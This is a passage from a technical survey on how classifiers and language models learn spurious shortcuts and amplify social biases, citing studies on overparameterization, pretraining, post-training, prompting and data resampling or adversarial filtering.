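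A simple experiment in the same paper trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes were interlocked, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow margin, the network relied on one coordinate and ignored the other. Longer training, a different optimizer and several common forms of regularization (penalties or other restraints meant to prevent overfitting) did not change this. Ignoring weaker features isn't always harmful, and it can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature also predicts the class in the test data.

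Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) provide evidence from text in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They planted a cue by adding a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI sentence pairs. The digit stood for the correct label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the experiment. Early in fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on test pairs in which the digit was always right and fell to almost 0% on test pairs in which it was always wrong.

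The decision rule contributes to this result. Before the model has learned to compare the sentences, every pair is ambiguous to it, so even a cue that is right 60% of the time can determine almost every answer. (An added digit is also easier to detect than most natural shortcuts.)

How much a model amplifies a skew appears to depend heavily on whether the cue or the task is easier to learn. Hall and colleagues turned some images into negatives and controlled how often each class appeared that way. When negatives were easier to recognize than the classes, the model strongly amplified the correlation early in training. When the classes were easier, the model's predictions were at first less skewed than the data. In comments, an identity term is probably easier to recognize than abuse, since it can be identified from a single word, whereas judging whether a comment is abusive can require the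 whole sentence.

Training can also favour one label because many weak features point to it. Leino and colleagues created data with equally common labels, one strong feature for each label, and 1,000 weak features that all pointed slightly towards the same label. Each weak feature should get a small weight, but stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, makes these weights too large when examples are scarce. The errors add up because they all favour the same label. The classifier gave that label to about 74% of the examples, although only half of them had it.

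The effect shrank as Leino and colleagues added training data, and it was weaker or less consistent with other training algorithms. It also lowered accuracy. In a network that predicted whether people in photographs had been labelled "attractive", removing the weak features from the last layer cut the excess from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. This kind of amplification can therefore be reduced without losing accuracy, unlike the kind caused by the decision rule.

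### Large models and memorized exceptions

With enough training, the classifier with two features would come to rely on the real signal alone. If some rule separates the training data perfectly, gradient descent without regularization approaches the separating rule with the widest margin as the number of steps grows without limit. In that example, with both features on the same scale, that rule uses only the real signal. In real data, though, the signal for the task is noisy, and a large model can memorize the exceptions instead.

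In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied models larger than necessary to fit every training example. Such a model can reach zero training error by following the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions, or by using the real signal and memorizing the examples in which that signal is too noisy. The researchers argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorization.

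In their simulated data, 300 of the 3,000 training examples were exceptions to the shortcut. The features that carried the real signal were so noisy that, by a rough calculation from the published settings, even the best rule based on them would get about 16% of all examples wrong, or around 480. A model that followed the shortcut therefore had fewer examples to memorize than one that followed the real signal. If the shortcut had failed in half of the examples, a model that followed it would have had to memorize 1,500, and following the real signal would have required less memorization. In the simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group when exceptions were rare, and better when the groups were balanced.

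The proof replaces the number of memorized examples with the size of the model's weights. In a linear model with many extra noise features, memorizing an example means putting weight on the particular noise in that example. Training leads to the solution with the smallest squared weights $\lVert w \rVert^2$ that fits all the data with a fixed margin. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise features. For some constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, and with high probability,

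$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first bound applies to a suitable solution that relies on the shortcut, and the second to every solution that ignores it. The first grows with the number of exceptions and the second with the size of the whole dataset, so the model learns the shortcut if exceptions are rare enough. A sufficiently large model then misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. A model without the noise features, trained with extra weight on the exceptions, can misclassify less than a quarter of its worst group. The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, a far smaller share than in most of the datasets discussed here.

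The experiments with real data used images. One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on this task, weighting the loss so that every group counted equally. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%, even though their average error was lower. With plain ERM, error on the worst group was high at every size.

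The experiments therefore show that model size can cancel the benefit of reweighting. In the linear model, this happens because once the model can fit every example, the solution with the widest margin is the same whatever the weights are. Methods that change the loss to protect the worst-performing group, such as group distributionally robust optimization, face a related difficulty in large models.

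Other studies have not found that larger models are generally worse for small groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues trained image models and BERT models of many sizes with plain ERM. Increasing model size did not hurt performance on the worst group in any setting. On MultiNLI, larger pretrained BERT models did better on the worst group, while the performance of models trained from scratch stayed about the same as size increased.

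Label imbalance may explain some of the disagreement. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models usually improved worst-group accuracy, but only when combined with a suitable method for balancing the labels. MultiNLI's labels are balanced, whereas in CivilComments non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one.

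Small models can amplify bias too. When Hall and colleagues varied the depth, width and regularization of image models, amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and higher above and below it. They suggest that a low-capacity model must rely on whatever is easiest to recognize, while a high-capacity model learns both the task and the group and uses the group to make its predictions more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width. The regularization strength that minimized amplification was nearly three times the one that maximized accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may accept more amplification than necessary.

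### Amplification between groups of equal size

None of the causes so far explains why a model should treat two groups unequally when they are equally large and the data contain no shortcut. The theory by Subramonian and colleagues, which compares a joint model with separate models for each group, covers this case. Its subject is ridge regression, a linear method that predicts a number and penalizes large weights. Each group $s$ has normally distributed features $x$ and its own true weights $w_s^*$, and an example's label is $x^\top w_s^*$ plus random noise. To imitate neural networks of different sizes, a fixed random matrix $S$ compresses or expands the $d$ features into $m$ new ones. The joint model then learns the parameters

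$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i^\top S\eta - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \eta \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Subramonian and colleagues let $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow without limit while the ratios between them stay fixed. This yields formulas for each group's expected error, which closely matched their simulations.

In the main simulations, the groups were equally large but differed in the variance of their features and in their true weights. A single joint linear model can't match both sets of weights. When there were more features than examples, large joint models had a greater disparity than large separate models. The amplification was especially strong when the numbers of features and examples were nearly equal.

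Part of the measured amplification comes from comparing a joint model with separate models of the same size that each have less data. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 500 from each group, and more features than examples. The joint model's disparity is largest at around 1,000 parameters, where the model can just fit all its data, including the noise. The separate models reach this point at about 500 parameters, because each has only half the examples. The ratio of the joint model's disparity to that of the separate models therefore falls below one at 500 parameters and peaks at 1,000. The rise and fall of the error around such a point is called double descent. Subramonian and colleagues stress that double descent doesn't explain all their results, and in some settings the ratio stays above one well beyond the peak.

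The penalty has opposite effects on small and large models. In an experiment with three features for every four examples, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the disparity, and amplified it more as the penalty weakened. Models with fewer parameters generally reduced it. Under a strong penalty, the ratio was close to one in both cases. Subramonian and colleagues treat a weaker penalty as equivalent to longer training, with $\lambda = 1/t$ after training time $t$, and conclude that there may be a best time to stop training.

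However, useless models can also have a ratio close to one. An extremely strong penalty pushes every model's predictions towards zero, so the joint and separate models make the same errors. Subramonian and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty or stopping time based on both overall error and amplification.

It is uncertain how far the theory applies to a fine-tuned language model. The theory's networks have no nonlinear steps, and earlier work had shown that random-feature models often cannot learn even a single unit from an ordinary network. The link between penalty and training time is also approximate. Because the models predict a number, the theory leaves out the decision rule, which can turn a small difference in probability into a different label. The theory correctly predicted that a joint network would reduce the disparity between the coloured digits, but nobody tested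 it on text.

### What pretraining changes

A pretrained language model starts with some knowledge useful for the task, so the real signal may not be much harder to learn than the shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They then repeated the experiment with Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of question pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, using PAWS as the counterpart to HANS. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

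| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

RoBERTa's pretraining used ten times as much text as BERT's. A larger model and more pretraining text both helped on HANS, but neither made much difference on PAWS.

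Tu and colleagues show that pretraining made the models better at generalizing from the exceptions in the fine-tuning data, but that the models still needed those exceptions to handle the grammar that HANS tests. MNLI contains 727 pairs without entailment in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues report a lower count, evidently because they used a different criterion. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. At a removal level of 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing on HANS, like the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect.

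A model needs more exceptions when they are more complicated. QQP contains 247 pairs like those in PAWS, which was apparently too few. When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on the test patterns, with 11,990 examples of each, all the models soon reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. The HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average about 9 words, compared with about 21 for PAWS.

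A larger pretrained model is therefore most likely to help when the training data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut and the pattern behind them is simple enough to learn from that many examples. The models in this experiment date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may need fewer exceptions. But if the shortcut holds in every fine-tuning example, the loss does not penalize even a very large model for using it.

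The exceptions also take longer to learn, as gradient starvation would predict. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off would miss most of the gain on HANS.

Longer training can also reduce accuracy. When LaBonte and colleagues compensated for the label imbalance in CivilComments by showing BERT the toxic comments more often, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. They believe the model overfitted to the smallest group of toxic comments because it saw each one repeatedly.

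## How large language models acquire bias in pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

After pretraining, a large language model usually goes through post-training, in which developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Bias can enter at either stage, or later through fine-tuning or the prompt. Training on text written by another model can also introduce that model's biases. It is often hard to tell which stage caused a classifier's errors, because the same stereotypes tend to occur in both the pretraining text and the labelled examples.

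### Pretraining

Pretraining minimizes the same loss as classification, with the next token as the label, so it too pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, such as how often "he" rather than "she" follows "the engineer said that". *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B with its public pretraining corpus, Dolma. Before any post-training, the shares of men and women in the model's outputs for different occupations correlated strongly with those in the corpus, but the share of women was smaller in the outputs for every occupation. This increases the imbalance in occupations where most people in the corpus are men, and works against it where most are women.

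A correlation does not show which features of the corpus matter. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested one feature, the frequency of gendered pronouns, by changing it. Pythia is a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Starting from saved copies of four of these models, the researchers repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For one model, they also did this for the last 21%. Since nothing else changed, the pronouns must have caused any consistent difference.

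On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way, the retrained models chose the stereotyped answer less often at every size. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to more and less stereotypical sentences. The drop was clearest in the larger models, which were initially more biased. These scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues did not establish whether the models or the benchmark caused the fluctuations.

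The experiment shows that pronoun frequencies in pretraining affect a model's associations. It doesn't show that balanced pronouns would remove the bias, because replacing masculine pronouns throughout skews the text the other way instead of balancing it. It also tests the change only at the end of training, and neither benchmark measures a text classifier's errors.

### Post-training

Developers often expect post-training to reduce such biases. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined this in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a newer open model. OLMo 3's developers published a copy of the model after pretraining and after each of three post-training steps. The first step is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the second is direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and the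 third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Gadhia and colleagues prompted each copy to write stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. A separate language model inferred the gender, which it did correctly for 90.5% of stories whose prompts had stated it. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimization and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the pretrained model's characters in an occupation were female, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise that share to about 76%.

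The stereotypes remained, with secretaries still the most likely to be women and carpenters the least. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of female characters was already higher than the share of women in the US workforce, and post-training widened this difference. Whether that counts as more or less bias depends on the baseline, and Gadhia and colleagues do not treat the workforce figures as a target.

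The supervised fine-tuning data do not obviously explain the shift. Across about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, female words and pronouns occur 7.7% more often than male ones, a small difference compared with odds that more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men, which would suggest a shift in the opposite direction.

Part of the first jump may come from the prompts. The pretrained model could not follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the beginning of a first-person description to continue, while they told the later copies to write a story. The later copies can be compared directly with each other, but the confidence intervals of their odds ratios overlap widely, so it is less certain that each further step of post-training added to the shift.

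### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to rely on the form of an instruction. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries usually have one structure, a model can learn to associate that structure with a certain kind of answer. In their example, a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This example alone is weak evidence that the model relied on structure, since the word "Paris" is enough to suggest France.

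Their main experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 artificial examples, using a different sentence structure for each type of fact. The wording was deliberately vague, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid hinting at the topic. The instruction-tuned 13B model completed 94% of the test items correctly with the matching structure, but only 40% with a structure from another type of fact. Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the matching structure left accuracy at 93%. The smaller models had similar drops when the structure changed, so larger size did not solve the problem.

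All these models had already been pretrained, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can create a link between structure and topic, but not that ordinary pretraining does. Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from a common instruction-tuning collection, in one test rewording the instructions with synonyms. In that test, OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy when the structures came from the same domain and 48% when they came from another. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was only 33% in both cases. On natural language inference, OLMo's accuracy fell from 61% to 46% and Llama's only from 84% to 81%.

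These results are harder to interpret than those on the artificial data. Shaib and colleagues could not determine exactly which templates had occurred with which tasks in training, so they inferred this from the models' performance. If they classed a template as familiar because the model did well with it, the model would probably do somewhat worse on the other templates even if it had not learned a shortcut.

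### Concepts as shortcuts, in training data and in prompts

A classifier can also learn a shortcut based on a topic, whatever words express it. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines cases such as food in restaurant reviews. If most reviews that mention food are positive, a classifier may treat any mention of food as a sign of approval. It can then label a complaint about a "Thai steak" as positive even if these words never occurred in its training data, because language models represent related words by similar vectors.

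Four of the five datasets in the study had no labels for concepts, so Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) add them. ChatGPT first listed the concepts in each text. The researchers chose frequent ones that should not affect the right answer, such as music in film reviews, and ChatGPT then marked the texts that contained them. ChatGPT repeated the marking, and the researchers kept only the results that matched in both rounds. They checked the method on restaurant reviews that people had already labelled for mentions of service. ChatGPT was right 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% rate at which the human annotators agreed with each other on average.

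For two labels, positive (1) and negative (0), the bias for a concept $c$ is

$$\mathrm{Bias}(c) = \big[A_1(c) - A_1(\neg c)\big] - \big[A_0(c) - A_0(\neg c)\big],$$

where $A_1(c)$ is the accuracy on positive texts that contain the concept and $A_1(\neg c)$ the accuracy on positive texts that don't. $A_0$ is the same for negative texts. If mentioning music raises accuracy on positive reviews by 5 points and lowers it on negative ones by 7, the bias is 12 points. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because the gain and the loss nearly cancel. For datasets with more than two labels, the metric averages over all pairs of labels.

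Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each original dataset and on a more skewed version, made by removing every text that contained a given concept, such as food, but had the less common kind of label for it. Averaged over 12 concepts in four collections of reviews, the size of the bias rose from 3.5 points to 8.6. The bias for food in one collection went from −0.7 to 14.9, but the bias for music in film reviews fell from 12.1 to 8.3. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters followed a similar overall pattern, so the effect isn't limited to small encoders.

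Examples in a prompt had much less influence. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight examples in each prompt, four of which contained the concept. In skewed prompts, those four all had one label and the other four had the opposite label. In balanced prompts, each group of four had both labels equally often. The average size of the bias was 3.6 points with balanced prompts and 4.4 with skewed ones, and for at least three of the 12 concepts the bias moved against the direction of the skew. They suspect that a few examples are not enough to create a strong shortcut.

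Balancing the examples in the prompt did not remove all the bias, however. It was still 11.6 points for style in shoe reviews and 9.5 for colour. The labels in the prompt can't explain the remaining bias, which may come from the model's earlier training or from some kinds of reviews being harder to classify than others.

For the fine-tuned models, the researchers tried three remedies on the eight concepts with the clearest bias:

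| Training data for DistilBERT | Average size of the bias |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 points |
| Ten words most associated with the concept masked | 4.4 points |
| Texts removed until the labels were balanced | 3.4 points |
| Texts added until the labels were balanced | 2.7 points |

The added texts were counterfactual examples, which ChatGPT generated by inserting the concept into reviews that lacked it while keeping the sentiment, for instance by adding a sentence about limited food choices to a negative review of a zoo. Adding these texts also raised accuracy on texts with the concept from 79.2% to 80.4%, whereas removing texts often lowered accuracy. Masking had little effect, probably because people can mention food or style in far more than ten ways. Even the best method left a bias of 9.2 points for style.

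### Prompted classifiers without examples

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on the Bias in Bios data without fine-tuning or labelled examples in the prompt. For each of the 28 occupations, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, with names and gendered pronouns removed. They inserted each of 470 first names into every biography and asked the model for the person's occupation, using more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Because the biographies were the same for every name, differences in the results between names must come from the names themselves.

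For each occupation, An and colleagues correlated the true positive rate for each first name with the share of Americans with that name who are women. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians, 93% of whom are women in the dataset, and −0.55 for pastors, 24% of whom are women. The model classified the author of a book of religious devotions for sports fans as a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, and as a journalist when it was Alejandra or Margarete. It misclassified a dietitian as a personal trainer when the name was Duc or Hunter.

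A correlation measures how consistently accuracy changes with the name, not by how much, so a correlation of 0.68 could come from a small but consistent difference in the true positive rate. Because the correlations for pastors and dietitians have opposite signs, an average over occupations could be close to zero even if the model treats names unequally in many of them.

An and colleagues looked for the source of these errors in the models' internal vectors. They calculated a direction that separates words such as "she" and "he", then measured how far each name's vector lay towards the female end. In Llama, names with more feminine vectors generally raised the probability of "dietitian" and lowered that of "pastor". Across occupations, the strength of this link correlated with the measured bias in predictions at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral 7B. But the vector measure missed biased predictions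 for some occupations, including nurses, and indicated a bias for physicians that the predictions did not have, so the classifier's answers still need to be tested directly.

More recent figures come from Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. They had 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters classify 30,000 biographies from the same dataset. The models saw a list of the 28 occupations but no examples. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6%, and the gender gap from 13.3% to 28.7%. This gap is the total variation distance between the occupations that a model predicts for women and for men:

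$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{28}\big|P(\hat Y=k \mid \text{woman}) - P(\hat Y=k \mid \text{man})\big|.$$

The measure is 0% if the model predicts each occupation for the same share of women as of men, and 100% if it never predicts the same occupation for both women and men.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3% |
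| OLMo 2 7B | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.9% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.6% | 23.5% |

The model with the smallest gap was also the second least accurate. A program that always answered "professor" would have no gap and would be right 30.0% of the time, more often than either SmolLM2 model. The gap still varied considerably among useful models. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 2B were almost equally accurate, but their gaps differed by 7 percentage points.

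These figures cannot show whether the models amplified the skew in the data. Women and men in the dataset have different occupations, so a classifier that made no errors would also have a gap, and Kher and colleagues do not compare the models with that baseline. The TV gap also cannot be compared with a TPR gap, which is measured only between people with the same occupation.

The same paper includes toxicity results for 56 older models, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. The models classified 2,000 comments from CivilComments, half of which mentioned Black people and half white people. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, a model that called none of them toxic would have been right 70.6% of the time. Only six models did better. Four others had exactly this accuracy and no gap between the two groups, so a small gap in such a test can simply mean that the model doesn't do the task. Llama 2 7B, one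 of the six, had an accuracy of 72.0%, but the shares of comments it called toxic differed by 23.1 percentage points between the groups.

### Preferences for label names and positions

Prompted classifiers can also favour a label because of its name. In *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked language models to sort requests into dozens of categories. On one dataset, Llama 2 70B tended to choose the labels "movies" and "convert" whatever the correct answer was.

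A likely reason is that the model chooses a label by predicting the words of its name. A word's logit depends on the text being classified and on how probable the word is after this kind of prompt in general. Suppose a request favours the label "currency" over "convert" by one logit, but "convert" starts with an advantage of two. The model then gives "convert" a probability of 73% and "currency" 27%. Renaming a label can therefore change the predictions even if its meaning stays the same. Calibration methods try to estimate the initial advantage and subtract it. Label names have no such effect in a fine-tuned classifier with a separate output layer, because the layer learns a score for each label without using its name.

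The order of the labels also affected accuracy. Always placing the correct label first changed the accuracy of Llama 2 70B by about 35% relative to a random order, and that of Qwen 72B by about 39%. GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by less than 10% wherever the correct label was placed. Adding labelled examples to the prompt altered the models' biases towards certain positions but did not remove them.

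These problems were worse with long lists of labels. GPT-3.5 was right 94.3% of the time when it chose between two labels, but only 32.5% of the time with 60. Lu and colleagues therefore had the model narrow down the list and then compare the remaining labels in pairs. With this method, GPT-3.5 averaged 62.0% accuracy on difficult samples from four datasets, compared with 54.3% when it reasoned about the full list with the help of examples. The method requires several requests to the model for each text instead of one.

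### Pretraining or task data?

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier's bias comes mainly from pretraining or from the labelled data for its task. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to classifiers fine-tuned from it. If so, correcting the pretrained model once would help with many tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2022 on occupation and toxicity classification. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments with BERT and mostly agreed with their results.

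Baksi and colleagues changed BERT before fine-tuning it, either by adding random noise to its word vectors or by starting from random weights, so that there was no pretraining at all. Neither intervention consistently changed the bias of the resulting classifiers. For occupations, they also fitted the regression

$$\log \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 u_y + \beta_2 \pi_y,$$

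where $u_y$ measures how strongly the model linked occupation $y$ with "she" rather than "he" before fine-tuning, and $\pi_y$ is the share of women among the biographies for that occupation. The share of women in the task data had the larger coefficient. A similar regression for toxicity gave the same ranking, although the pretrained model's associations mattered more there than for occupations.

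The regression does not prove that the share of women causes the bias. When Baksi and colleagues removed biographies to make this share more equal, the pretrained BERT's bias stayed the same. It fell only after they deleted the 75 words most closely related to "he" and "she" from the texts. The share of women apparently reflected other differences between the biographies of women and men.

Their toxicity results also fit poorly with the paper's title. Deleting identity terms from the training comments reduced bias only if the model had no pretraining and the researchers deleted every mention. Baksi and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned from its pretraining text that "gay" often occurs in insults, and could therefore treat the word as toxic even if it never appeared in the task data. The model without pretraining acquired the same bias from a handful of mentions in the task data.

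Prompted models provide the clearest evidence that earlier training is enough to produce such a bias. An and colleagues gave the models no labelled biographies to learn from, yet the models' accuracy depended on stereotypes about names. BERT without pretraining learns a similar bias from labelled examples alone. Either source can therefore be enough when both contain the same stereotypes, and it then makes little sense to ask what percentage of the bias comes from each.

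A better test would use pretraining and fine-tuning data with conflicting gender associations. Researchers could reverse the gendered pronouns in pretraining, as Biderman and colleagues did, then fine-tune the model on varying numbers of ordinary biographies. With hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, the fine-tuning data would probably have more influence on the model's bias, as they seem to in the BERT experiments on occupations. With only a few examples, or for words that the examples don't contain, the model would rely mostly on its pretraining.

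The labelled data are the natural place to start for a developer who fine-tunes a classifier, because the developer can change them and Zhou and colleagues' experiments show that such changes affect the result. The toxicity experiments are a reason to also test the finished model on terms that are rare or absent in those data. A developer who only prompts a model has no task data to correct, and post-training may have shifted the model's associations in a direction that word counts in its training data would not reveal.

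## Balancing, filtering and rewriting the training data

A developer who can edit the labelled data can change how often existing examples appear, remove some, add new ones, or alter the texts. All these methods are meant to make a feature such as an identity term less useful for guessing the label. They differ in how much the developer must know about the skew beforehand and in how much useful data is lost.

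### Resampling

Resampling changes the proportions of the groups in a dataset without changing any text. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) counted the training comments in CivilComments in four groups, defined by label and by whether a comment mentions any of the eight annotated identities. A developer can make these groups equal in size by cutting each one down to the size of the smallest (subsampling) or by repeating comments until each group is as large as the largest (oversampling).

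| Group | Comments | Removed by subsampling | Copies added by oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 77,606 | 57,849 |
| Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 135,455 | 0 |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 | 5,053 | 130,402 |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 0 | 135,455 |
| Total | 269,038 | 218,114 | 323,706 |

In the original data, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Subsampling and oversampling both raise the toxic share to 50% for both kinds of comment, so the mention alone no longer helps to predict the label. Subsampling does this by discarding 81% of the comments. Oversampling keeps them all, but each pass through the data takes 2.2 times as long and includes every comment from the smallest group nearly 12 times. The model can then memorize these comments, as BERT apparently did in LaBonte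 and colleagues' experiment.

Both procedures require a group label for every training example. Balancing only the toxic and non-toxic labels avoids this requirement, but it can widen the gap between groups. If a developer keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and an equal number of randomly chosen non-toxic ones, about 61% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 40% of the others. The gap grows from 8.5 percentage points to about 20. The two shares are also now on opposite sides of 50%, where the decision rule amplifies a gap most.

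Youbi Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each kind of balancing and with two more complex methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second model on data that repeats many times the examples the first one misclassified. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss. The researchers oversampled by drawing examples from small groups more often instead of storing copies. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

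| Method | Group labels for training | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| JTT | No | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Labels balanced by oversampling | No | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Labels balanced by subsampling | No | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Groups balanced by oversampling | Yes | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Groups balanced by subsampling | Yes | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 78.0% |

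On CivilComments, balancing the groups worked about as well as group DRO. Balancing by subsampling was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch across four datasets, two of them image datasets, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT.

Subsampling by label did worse than standard training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). Oversampling produced the same label proportions and raised accuracy, so the new proportions can't be the reason. The likely cause is the loss of the discarded comments. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random removal can leave almost no examples from groups that were already small.

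Balancing can remove too much data, as it does with MultiNLI. Its groups depend on whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Hypotheses with a negation word make up only 7% of the data, and 76% of them are contradictions. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 sentence pairs, so subsampling every group to that size leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues think that losing so much data cancels out the benefit of removing a fairly mild skew, and that group DRO can correct the skew more flexibly.

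Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. Picking settings by average accuracy on the validation data instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the final worst-group accuracy by 10 points for group subsampling and by 13 to 24 points for every other method. A developer who can label only a few thousand examples by group is therefore better off starting with the validation set.

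Oversampling also depends on early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. With neither, it lost 12 points on average, while group subsampling lost 1.5. The reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues tested had the same weakness in large models.

Balanced data also misrepresent how common each label is. A filter trained on the balanced comments learns that half of all comments are toxic, when the true share is 11%, and will tend to flag too many unless the developer corrects its outputs. (Instead of repeating old examples, developers can also have a language model write new ones for the small groups.)

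### Filtering out easy examples

Resampling only works on groups that someone has already identified. Adversarial filtering needs no such list. It removes the examples that a model can label too easily, on the assumption that shortcuts are what makes them easy. Early versions had to retrain a large model in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019), which presents a collection of pronoun puzzles, introduced a cheaper version called AFLite, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

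1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that sample aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector.
2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on the vectors in one part, and let it label the other part. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each example $i$ a predictability score, counting only the rounds in which the classifier had not trained on it:

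$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of predictions for } i}.$$

4. Remove the $k$ examples with the highest scores, provided that the scores reach a threshold $\tau$.
5. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than $k$ of them reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

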